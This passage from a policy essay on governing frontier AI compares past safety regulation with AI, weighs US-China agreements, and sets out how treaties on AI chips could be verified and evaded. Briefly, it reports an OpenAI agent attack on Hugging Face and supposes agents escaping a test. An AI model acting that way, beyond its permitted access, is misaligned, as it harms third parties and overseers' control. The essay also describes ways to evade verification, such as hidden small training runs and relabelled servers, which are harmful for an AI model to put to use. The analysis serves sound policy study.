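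After its early defeats, NHTSA relied more on recalling defective cars, which courts readily allowed. Mashaw and Harfst find that most of its later rules required technologies that carmakers were already installing. The American frontier AI laws look similar, since they mostly require the safety frameworks that big developers had already published. Such rules rarely end up in court, but they usually add little to what companies already do.

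### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Before the accident, many utility managers treated a nuclear plant like a coal plant and focused only on its output, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*.

Within the year, utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It inspects each plant about every two years, using teams that include staff from other companies' plants, and later began rating plants from 1 (best) to 5. Chief executives hear how their plants compare at a private meeting. A bad rating is embarrassing, and it also costs the utility money because the utilities' mutual insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

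The companies had a strong motive to police each other, because another accident anywhere could have turned the public against every reactor in the country. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes the result as a surprising success for self-regulation. No American reactor has since had an accident as serious. American plants ran at under 60% of capacity in 1980 and at about 90% in 2002, which suggests that better-run plants also made more money. But the government tightened its own rules after the accident and the industry's ownership changed, so these improvements can't all be credited to INPO.

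INPO also needed the backing of a regulator. For years it had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania without getting its owner to fix the problems. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then sent the company a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives left.

The commission was not always so tough. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group POGO, quotes a commission official complaining in 1987 that the agency had essentially left the industry to regulate itself. The report also accuses the commission of licensing plants without resolving significant safety problems.

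INPO was possible partly because a disaster at one utility would hurt them all, and the same is true of the few leading frontier AI companies. But most utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies, so an engineer from one company could inspect another's plant without helping a competitor. An OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic would learn things worth billions of dollars. AI companies would probably need independent inspectors instead, and they have no mutual insurer to base premiums on the inspectors' ratings.

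### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap chemicals used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 two chemists predicted that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978. Lee and colleagues note that the replacement propellants and pumps turned out to be cheaper.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. As substitutes improved, they agreed to phase them out completely, with a 1996 deadline for rich countries.

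The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* explains that the treaty removed the advantage of staying outside by banning trade in the controlled chemicals between members and non-members. Suppose a country saves $100 million a year by staying out, but loses $2 million a year for each member it can no longer trade with. It gains $40 million by staying out if there are 30 members, but loses $20 million if there are 60. So once enough countries have joined, the rest have a reason to follow. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a company gained more from skipping a safety measure if its rival adopted the measure.

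Poorer countries needed a different incentive. Developing countries got later deadlines if they used less than 0.3 kg of these chemicals per person, a limit given in UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol and the Green Economy* (2014). They also got money from a fund that paid out $3.63 billion between 1991 and 2021 (Environmental Investigation Agency, *Polluting the Protocol*, 2024), about as much as OpenAI now takes in every four weeks.

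The treaty also had failures. Old equipment and stockpiles still leak. Many of the substitutes are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments had to amend the treaty again in 2016. An OECD study lists CFC smuggling among the treaty's compliance problems. In 2018 scientists discovered from air samples that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

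The biggest difference for AI is that it has no good substitute. Customers barely notice which gas propels a deodorant, but a government that gave up the most powerful AI models would lose military and economic advantages that no safer product could yet replace. Air measurements also can't reveal a secret training run, though a treaty could restrict trade in the chips it needs.

### What frontier AI has and lacks

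| | Measurable target | Credible penalty | Few firms | Available technology |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car emissions | Yes | Mostly, despite delays | Yes | Nearly ready in 1970 |
| Airbags | Yes, after disputes over the test | Not until the mid-1980s | Yes | On sale by 1974, but imperfect |
| Nuclear operators | Partly, through inspectors' ratings | Yes, through premiums and shutdowns | Dozens | Yes; mostly better management |
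| CFCs | Yes | Yes, through the trade ban | Yes, among producers | Yes for spray cans, later for other uses |
| Frontier AI in December 2026 | For some techniques | In the EU, but untested; weak in the US | Yes, at the frontier | For monitoring and misuse filters, but not for reliable alignment |

Monitoring AI agents looks most like the catalytic converter because the technology exists, an inspector could check whether it is running, and only a few companies would have to install it first. A law could require developers to monitor every agent run and set a fine for each unmonitored one, as the Clean Air Act did for each illegal car.

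A deadline for reliable alignment would be much riskier. Carmakers in 1970 at least knew what they had to remove from the exhaust, and when they missed a deadline, the government moved it and they kept selling cars, which meant more years of smog. If AI developers missed a deadline for controlling a dangerous model, letting them carry on could be catastrophic, so the rule would have to stop them until they succeeded.

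These histories probably make regulation look more effective than it usually is, because the industry adopted the technology in each one. *Radical Technology-Forcing* describes weaker results from the pollution laws of the 1970s. Companies met nearly all the first standards by adding existing equipment, states failed to set strict air pollution limits, and it became clear that the EPA would relax its deadlines.

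Most of these reforms also followed harm that the public could see, such as smog, road deaths or a reactor accident. The American ban on CFC spray cans is an encouraging exception, since it came seven years before scientists reported the ozone hole. But spray cans were also the CFC product with the cheapest substitute.

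## What could countries agree on?

The usual objection to a national safety law is that it would let another country take the lead in AI. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House, said in September 2026 that a moratorium on AI development would make America lose its competitive edge over China. Governments face the same prisoner's dilemma here as companies do. Whether the objection is a good reason to reject a particular law depends on how big the country's lead is and how much the law would reduce it.

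### How much of the lead would safety use up?

American leaders disagree about the size of the lead. Trump said it was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Amodei put it at six to twelve months in his November essay, according to Xataka's *Anthropic y OpenAI dicen haber levantado el pie del acelerador*.

Cheap measures, like the classifiers that add about 1% to Anthropic's computing costs, would use up almost none of the American lead over China. Compulsory delays, such as Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next one, could use up a lot. If each wait held American developers back for its full length and Chinese developers never waited, two 90-day waits would erase a six-month lead, and about six 60-day waits would erase a twelve-month lead. The actual loss would be smaller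 because developers can do other work while they wait.

Amodei accepts that democracies can't slow down by more than their lead without letting Chinese projects pull ahead, but he also wants an extra year or two of alignment work. He estimates that American companies could get only six to twelve months of that by themselves, so the rest would require a bigger lead or China's cooperation. This assumes that Chinese developers would keep up their speed if the Americans slowed down, but they might slow down a little too, because they would have less to copy.

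Many Americans worry that China has hidden advantages that would let it catch up quickly. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who researches Chinese AI at the research group GovAI, concludes that neither electricity nor talent would matter much during a slowdown. Qian points out that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but is short of the advanced chips it would need to turn the extra power into useful computation. Chinese researchers also aren't leaving America in large numbers. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Qian's argument is convincing for a slowdown of several months, but a pause of several years would give China time to make better chips.

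Open-weight models are a harder problem because they cross borders easily. Airbnb's chief executive said in 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen, a model from China's Alibaba. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability. So if an American law kept a dangerous ability out of every American model, a criminal might get it from a foreign open-weight model within a year. The law would still give defenders some time to prepare, but it couldn't keep the ability from criminals for long unless other countries had similar rules.

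DigiChina's *Forum* mentions media reports that Beijing could restrict access to Chinese open-source models, though it is unclear whether the motive is safety or keeping the technology in China.

### What a large market can demand

A government can sometimes change foreign companies' behaviour without any agreement. The law professor Anu Bradford calls the European version of this the Brussels effect. A company that sells in the EU has to meet EU rules there, and making one product for the whole world may be cheaper than making a separate one for the EU. Apple, for example, put USB-C ports on new iPhones everywhere in 2023, although only the EU was about to require them.

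A European rule that required developers to filter dangerous material out of training data would probably spread further than one that required classifiers. Filtering changes the model itself, so a developer that wanted an unfiltered version for other markets would have to train a second model, whereas it could use a classifier in Europe and switch it off elsewhere.

A developer can also stay out of the market. A company that makes $300 million a year in the EU would comply with a European safety rule that cost it $100 million. But if the rule also slowed its development and lost it $400 million a year elsewhere, it would do better to leave. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its models from the EU, blaming uncertainty about the rules. Market access is a good way to spread cheap safety measures, but a poor way to make the whole industry slow down.

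Control over market access gives the US and China, the two countries that matter most, little influence over each other's AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, so Chinese rules give them no commercial reason to change anything. Chinese companies do have customers abroad, but one that gives its model weights away may earn too little in Europe to fear losing that market. The EU's AI Act also covers powerful open-weight models, but it is hard to collect a fine from a company with no European business.

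### Warnings and shared research

Countries that won't accept common rules could still warn each other about accidents. Through an incident channel, such as the one the United States and China agreed to in September, each government would alert the other when an AI system causes or threatens serious harm across borders. Both have a reason to join because an accident can look like an attack. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Beijing might think Washington had ordered it, and an early phone call could prevent retaliation.

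But governments can only share incidents they know about, so the channel needs domestic laws that make companies monitor their agents and report incidents quickly. OpenAI took about eight days to notice the Hugging Face breach, and even then had no duty to tell California. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese AI strategy institute, wants compulsory reporting and a shared definition of an AI accident, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

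Governments and companies could also share safety research. The Singapore Consensus, which came out of a meeting in May 2026, lists the research its contributors think should come first. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. Casper and Mindermann argue that sharing much of this work "serves every party at little to no competitive cost". For example, companies could share filters that remove weapons-related material from training data. Such filtering is currently the hardest safeguard to strip out of an open-weight model after release, so every country benefits when a foreign developer uses it.

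Safety research that also makes models more useful is harder to share. Training on human feedback, for example, was safety work that helped create a huge consumer market. A company that discovers something similar will want to keep it to itself. The Singapore Consensus exempts sensitive intellectual property, which could include a lot of valuable work.

Shared research alone also won't get a technique adopted. The Singapore Consensus, which is explicitly not a policy document, acknowledges that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. It calls for stronger incentives and accountability so that developers use the methods they already have.

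### Common standards with trade access as the reward

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes a way to make shared standards binding. An international organisation would set minimum standards and certify countries whose regulators enforced them. The organisation would check governments rather than individual companies, much as the UN's aviation agency audits national aviation authorities. Each government would keep control of its own inspections and could protect its companies' secrets.

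Any country could join, and trade restrictions would give it a reason to. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries AI chips. Suppose a country exports $200 billion of affected goods to members each year at a 10% profit margin, and its AI developers save $1 billion a year by ignoring the standards. If the ban cut those exports by more than 5%, the country would lose more profit than its developers save, so joining would be worthwhile.

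Members of an AI safety agreement could press other countries to join by banning goods made with uncertified AI, but this would work much better on small countries than on China. China produces more than a quarter of the world's manufactured goods, so members that banned goods made with uncertified Chinese AI would hurt themselves badly. The ban would also be hard to enforce. Almost any exporter may now use AI to write software, design parts or answer customers, and a customs officer can't tell which model a shoe factory used. A narrower ban on AI services and AI-powered products would be easier to enforce but would put less pressure on a country to join.

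The Montreal Protocol's trade ban avoided much of this problem because it started with a short list of chemicals. The AI plan also covers only civilian uses, so a government could keep its most dangerous work in a military laboratory.

### Red lines

Countries could instead agree on a few things that no AI system may do and a few that nobody may use AI for. More than 200 prominent people, including several Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025. They asked governments to agree on such limits, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. That deadline is less than a month away, and governments have not reached an agreement.

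The call didn't set a final list of red lines, but Chinese and Western scientists proposed some good examples at a 2024 meeting in Beijing. They said no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, help design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. Every country could join, and each would have a reason to, because an escaped model or an engineered virus could hurt its people wherever it came from. Red lines also seem less restrictive than a general slowdown, since a company can keep developing a model that doesn't cross them.

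A red line bans an outcome but doesn't specify how developers should avoid it. OpenAI didn't intend its agents to attack Hugging Face, so a treaty banning autonomous cyberattacks might not have changed what the company did in July. To prevent a similar accident, governments would have to turn the ban into duties, such as monitoring every agent, testing each model for the forbidden behaviour, and stopping work if a model fails. They would also have to agree on what the ban covers. Companies already use AI to help build new models, so a ban on self-improvement without human approval could forbid existing practice or almost nothing, depending on how "human approval" is defined.

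### A conditional slowdown

Under a conditional slowdown, each country would promise to limit its AI development as long as the others did the same. The United States and China could start one by themselves, since they have most of the leading developers. Either could join without fear of falling behind if it could tell whether the other was cheating.

Amodei's pacing plan includes an understanding of this kind with China. In January he was much more pessimistic and wrote that he couldn't see how anyone would convince authoritarian countries to stop. Altman told Fortune in September that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety.

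Neither Trump nor Xi seems interested in slowing AI development. The day after their September summit, Trump said that America was "not going to be putting on brakes". A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, had already called the American debate "fear-mongering", according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). Chinese experts quoted by Qi think that both the Americans who want a slowdown and those who don't are trying to contain China.

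To see the reason for that suspicion, suppose American models are nine months ahead. If both countries halved their speed, the gap in ability would stay the same, but China would need 18 months rather than nine to reach the level of today's American models. If both countries instead agreed to stop at a fixed level of ability, the Americans would get there first and lose their lead as the Chinese caught up. We should therefore expect the two governments to prefer different rules even if they are equally worried about safety.

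Their experts' positions roughly fit this pattern. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Amodei wants a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little human help. A system that can build its successor might well rewrite its goals, so the two men might both support a rule against fully automated AI research. Such a rule would slow both countries only where AI had started to replace the researchers.

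The best objection to a conditional slowdown is that a country might comply in public and race in secret. If a hidden project could produce a decisive military advantage, even a small chance of cheating might make the other side refuse to sign.

### A halt to superintelligence

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, want a much stricter agreement. Their 2025 draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of runs above 10^22. The ban's threshold is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's, so nobody could legally train another frontier model. People could keep using existing models that were safe enough.

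The draft would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, because better methods could let someone build a dangerous model with less computation. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and other countries would join. Members could use sanctions or sabotage against a country that tried to build superintelligence anyway, and military force as a last resort.

MIRI's researchers think every country has a reason to join an agreement because nobody can win the race to build superintelligence. If the first superintelligence would kill everyone, including its makers, a government gains nothing by building it before its rivals do. Countries would then not be in a prisoner's dilemma, because each would do worse by racing than by stopping, even if its rival raced.

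Much depends on whether governments believe that. An official who puts the chance of disaster at 5%, and thinks the winner would otherwise dominate the world, could still want to race. Giving up better models also means giving up better medicines and cheaper services, perhaps for decades. A ban on some kinds of research would require governments to police what scientists study and publish. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that the political will for their agreement doesn't yet exist.

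Some Chinese scientists fear that AI could be catastrophic. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warning the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, says that unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts on loss of control have continued despite recent tensions. These warnings and talks make agreement more plausible, but scientists don't make Chinese policy, and MIRI has an interest in finding encouraging quotations.

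### Deterrence or a lead instead of a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that fear of sabotage could restrain countries without a treaty that bans superintelligence. A government that saw a rival about to gain overwhelming power through AI would sabotage the project. It could start with spying and cyberattacks on the training run, and in the worst case bomb the data centres. Each country would know this, so none would race for dominance. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the great powers' situation.

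The attraction is that neither side has to trust the other or wait for a legislature, as long as each can do enough damage. The proposal also includes countries keeping advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and building up their own AI industries.

Nuclear deterrence works partly because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. But AI companies improve their models a little at a time, and nobody knows which training run would produce overwhelming power. A nervous government might attack too early and start a war, or wait too long. The threat of sabotage also gives a country a reason to hide its data centres, which would make mistakes more likely. To reduce these dangers, rivals would need to tell each other what they would treat as a provocation, and perhaps allow some inspections, which would give them much of what a treaty is supposed to provide.

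Deterrence also does little to get safety techniques used. A rival would fear an obedient American superintelligence at least as much as a badly monitored one, so better alignment wouldn't protect the project from attack. The threat could give companies more time for safety work, but someone would still have to make them do it.

Others think democracies should secure a lead before they bargain. In their view, authoritarian governments can't be trusted with the most powerful AI, and a large lead gives careful developers room to slow down. Amodei calls this "breathing room", and he would use it to pace development among democracies while negotiating with China. A bigger lead might also persuade China that it can't win the race and should accept a deal.

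The weakness is that nobody has said how large the lead has to be. Qian asked people in Washington and got no clear answer. Some ways to widen the lead also increase the danger, including recursive self-improvement, which Qian lists and Amodei wants to limit. A government may also keep accelerating and never feel safe enough to slow down. Supporters could avoid this by naming in advance the lead at which the country would start to pace itself, say 12 months on an agreed measure. Trump estimates that the United States is already that far ahead.

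### What governments have signed so far

Very little of what governments have agreed so far would make a developer use a safety technique.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they have agreed | Does it require a safety technique? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | Mostly European countries; the US has signed it, China has not | Governments that ratify it must assess and reduce AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Only in general terms; each government chooses the measures |
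| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | All UN members; 40 experts on the panel | To produce a yearly report on the evidence, and to hold meetings | No |
| AI summits (since 2023) | Dozens of countries, usually including the US and China | Voluntary declarations | No |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | The two governments | To discuss risks and benefits, and to tell each other about incidents | No |
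| Statement on military AI (November 2026) | The two presidents | To keep humans involved in military decisions, by the American account | Human oversight, but with no published rules |

The Council of Europe's convention comes closest, because it is a treaty and requires its members to manage AI risks. But it exempts national security and lets governments choose how to apply it to private companies. A country could probably comply without asking frontier developers for anything they don't already do, whereas the EU's AI Act requires much more.

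The UN panel can't tell anyone what to do either, but its reports could help governments agree on which dangers are real, as climate scientists' reports have done. China says it wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026), but the United States voted against appointing the panel's members. If the two governments keep these positions, they will probably need to strike a bargain before a global agreement is possible.

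Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held the first session of an AI dialogue during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The two countries' presidents then endorsed the dialogue and the incident channel. Bessent has suggested that later sessions could cover AI agents that nobody can control, and ways to keep cyber and biological weapons from terrorists and other groups (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). These are sensible places to start, because neither government gains if a criminal gets such a weapon.

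The Chinese side seemed to want specific rules for reporting incidents. In *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, cited people involved in the talks who hoped to define serious risks and decide which incidents each side must report. They also wanted a deadline for reports and some consequence for missing it. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the same day that there had been technical discussions but nothing to announce (IANS, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*).

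The next session was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Neither government appears to have announced that it happened. Free Press Journal says the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel is unclear, and that Bessent and He apparently didn't meet about AI at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The summit was a week before the planned session, so the officials could have met later without publicity. But two months after the presidents agreed to the channel, there is no public evidence that anyone can use it.

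Trump and Xi talked about AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. The Chinese account is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), which reports both accounts, quotes Xi saying only that the countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

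Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers many more decisions, so it is more ambitious but harder to interpret. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to approve every strike or could approve a whole operation and leave the rest to the software. Under the second reading, an army could give an AI system a list of a thousand targets and still claim that a human had made the decision.

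None of this covers what a company must do before it releases a model. In the Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri thinks the US and Chinese governments should discuss that next. They could start with one test that both already consider important, such as whether a model helps a novice make a biological weapon, and each require its own developers to run it. Neither country would have to slow its AI development or show the other its models, and a company that refused to run the test would break its own country's law.

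## How could an international agreement be verified and enforced?

If the United States and China both promised to make their developers test whether AI models could help someone make biological weapons, each would want to verify that the other had kept its promise. Most verification proposals start with AI chips, because chips are easier to find and count than anything else a frontier developer needs. An engineer can carry a model on a hard drive or email a better algorithm, but training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and months of work.

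Few companies can make advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Taiwan's TSMC produces almost all advanced logic chips and that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory used with them. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto silicon. Inspectors at a handful of factories could therefore count almost every new AI chip before it left.

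The chips also use a lot of electricity. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts day and night. It needs the kind of cooling plant that normally serves a much larger building, so it stands out in satellite images.

### How many chips would a cheat need?

A treaty might ban any training run above 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law. An H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so 100,000 of them would reach the limit in about 29 days, and 10,000 would take about 290 days.

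A cheat could break the 10^24 limit in MIRI's draft treaty with a much smaller site.

| H100s at the site | Power use | Time to reach 10^26 | Time to reach 10^24 | How easy is the site to find? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 29 days | 7 hours | Difficult to hide |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 290 days | 3 days | Mostly visible to satellites, unless somebody hides it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 8 years | 29 days | Its cooling looks like a hospital's or a hotel's |
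| 100 | 0.1 MW | 79 years | 290 days | It fits in a 12-metre container |

Inspectors mainly need to find sites with 10,000 chips or more to enforce the higher limit, but they might have to find sites as small as a shipping container to enforce the lower one.

The evidence on what satellites can spot is limited to one public study, in which software that examined satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, but a government could also try to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

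Sales records can help narrow the search. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. A million H100s could perform 10^26 operations in three days, but a government that put them all in one place would have to hide a gigawatt of power use.

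### Six ways to check

Besides finding the chips, inspectors need to check that a developer has described its computing truthfully, that the work it described follows the rules, and that its data centres did no undeclared work. A developer that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest of these checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all of these checks.

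Security features inside the AI chips would give inspectors the most information. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, and that software could make the chip sign a certificate stating what code and data produced a model. Confidential Computing would let inspectors test a model without seeing its weights. Several chip designers already offer or plan versions of Confidential Computing, and the UK's AI Security Institute has tried confidential tests with Anthropic. But anyone who broke a chip's security could forge its records, and researchers with small budgets have broken similar features in leading companies' products. Baker and colleagues doubt that current AI chips are secure enough, and replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

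Network taps are separate devices that copy a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers. Inspectors would check whether that data matched the training run the developer had described. Data centres could add some taps to their existing equipment, but a tap between servers misses the data passing between chips inside each server. Taps also can't read encrypted data without the key. Engineers would have to redesign the hardware around the chips to tap all the data. They would also have to work out how to recognise a disguised training run from the data.

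Sensors could measure the chips' power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals. Inspectors would rerun random pieces of the declared work on computers they trusted, then check whether the declared work explained all the power the chips had used. A developer could hide a small job within the sensors' margin of error, or might design fake data that passed the rerun. Researchers haven't solved these problems. Precise measurements might also need a sensor for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

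Whistleblower programmes rely on large projects being hard to keep secret. OpenAI credited 287 contributors on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 on its first Gemini models. Under such a programme, staff could see some of what their employer had told inspectors, meet inspectors regularly in person, and perhaps earn a reward for reporting a lie. Governments could start these programmes soon, but they would probably miss a violation by a small, carefully chosen team under surveillance. This weakness will grow as AI takes over more of the work from staff.

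Inspectors could also interview staff and look for contradictions between their answers. This needs no new technology and has precedents in arms control, but it fails if the staff lie well. Better lie detectors would help, though Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could abuse them.

National intelligence agencies already operate without the other country's permission, and can recruit spies, intercept messages and hack into computers. But nobody outside the agencies can tell how much they miss, and an agency that finds a violation may be unable to prove it to other countries without exposing its source.

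### What can inspectors check today?

Inspectors could use existing methods to check where most large data centres are, how many chips they contain and how much power they use, provided the host country let them in. That is enough to verify a treaty that limits the size of data centres or requires countries to switch chips off.

To verify a treaty that requires a safety technique, inspectors would need to know what AI chips had computed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the most feasible ones mostly offer monitoring or administrative enforcement. The mechanisms most needed for treaties, including meters inside the chips and proof of how a developer trained a model, are still in research and development.

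A treaty could require companies to use classifiers like Anthropic's, which flag about one query in 2,000. If inspectors ran the required classifier on a random sample of 10,000 real conversations, they would expect it to flag about five, and the chance of it having nothing to flag would be under 1%. If the company's model had answered all the flagged queries anyway, the company had probably switched its classifier off. A secure computer could run this test and release only a pass or a fail, so inspectors wouldn't read anyone's conversations.

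The test works only if the sample is random. A company could run its classifier on half its servers and show inspectors only the records from those servers, so inspectors would need taps or sensors to prove that the records were complete. Measuring power use probably couldn't show directly whether a classifier was on, because it adds only about 1% to the computation.

A ban on dangerous training data would be harder to check. Baker and colleagues think their methods could verify a rule covering 90% of a model's training data, but not necessarily one covering all of it, because small computing jobs are hard to detect. A developer could therefore train a model on filtered data for months, then secretly add the forbidden material in a short final run. Until the technology improves, governments would have to rely mostly on whistleblowers and on assessors who work inside the companies and are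 trusted by both countries.

### How verification wears out

Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. If they halve it every year, a model that once took 10^26 operations would take an eighth as many after three years, and a hidden site with 10,000 chips could train it in 36 days rather than 290. After seven years, the container with 100 chips could train it in under eight months.

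A treaty could lower its threshold every year, but inspectors would then have to find smaller and smaller sites. Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement is likely to hold back a particular ability indefinitely. They see verification as a way for governments to understand the newest abilities and prepare defences before everyone has those abilities. Limits on making chips could buy more time but would have major drawbacks.

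A party breaking the agreement could also spread a training run over many sites. Ten sites with 1,000 chips each would have as much computing power as one site with 10,000, and each would look like an ordinary commercial building. The best protection is to track every new chip from the factory onwards, which works however small the sites are. But tracking wouldn't reveal chips hidden before the treaty began. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before any other part of the system.

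Inspections could also expose secrets. A list of data centres would help an enemy choose targets, though the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were. A company would lose more if an inspection let someone steal its model weights. A network tap could contain hidden spying equipment, so both countries would have to agree on its design and take apart random samples to check them.

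Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can withdraw it. Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* quotes its technology editor as saying that you "can't stop software at the border". Governments would therefore have to require tests before a developer released the weights. Even then, someone could later retrain the model using too few chips for an inspector to notice.

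### Export controls as a trial run

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, and its experience shows how well a government can keep track of them. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had still brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, according to *Chip Smuggling* (2026), a post on the blog A Plebe's Site. This is a problem for a treaty, because even 290,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10^26 operations in about ten days.

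The alleged smuggling methods are fairly simple. Prosecutors accuse a Californian company owner of telling manufacturers that $300 million of hardware was for customers in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, then shipping it on to China (Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026)). In Taiwan, prosecutors have charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, in a case involving 130 advanced servers (China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026)).

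The largest alleged scheme sent about $2.5 billion of servers to China through a buyer in Bangkok. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* describes how the smugglers used a hair dryer to move labels from real servers to dummies to fool compliance officers. US officials say Nvidia should have noticed that the buyer didn't have the 100 megawatts of data centre space it needed for its purchases. Nvidia replies that a start-up's plans to grow are no reason for suspicion. A treaty could settle this dispute by requiring every buyer to prove before delivery that it has the space and power.

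Chinese companies could also avoid the export controls by renting chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence when a foreign data centre gives a company based in China access to more than about 750 H100s' worth of computing power. At the speed above, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations. The limit applies to the combined computing power of linked data centres, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that it can also cover chips already installed abroad. Suppliers must keep records of how each data centre checks who owns its customers.

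The rule may not survive a court challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the agency behind it once advised that providing computing capacity was outside its regulations. The agency now claims that its rules have barred renting out such capacity to Chinese companies since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

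Even so, the rule seems to be affecting Moonshot, which prefers to rent computing power overseas. An anonymous source who knows the company's operations told Reuters that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas access (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). It may not lose all of it, because it is already looking for more computing power in Europe and existing providers have until 17 February to get a licence. Moonshot has also been slowed by American companies' efforts to stop Chinese developers from training on American models' answers, so outsiders will struggle to separate the two effects.

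Congress may soon go further. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that congressional leaders have agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress hasn't yet passed:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to advanced chips.
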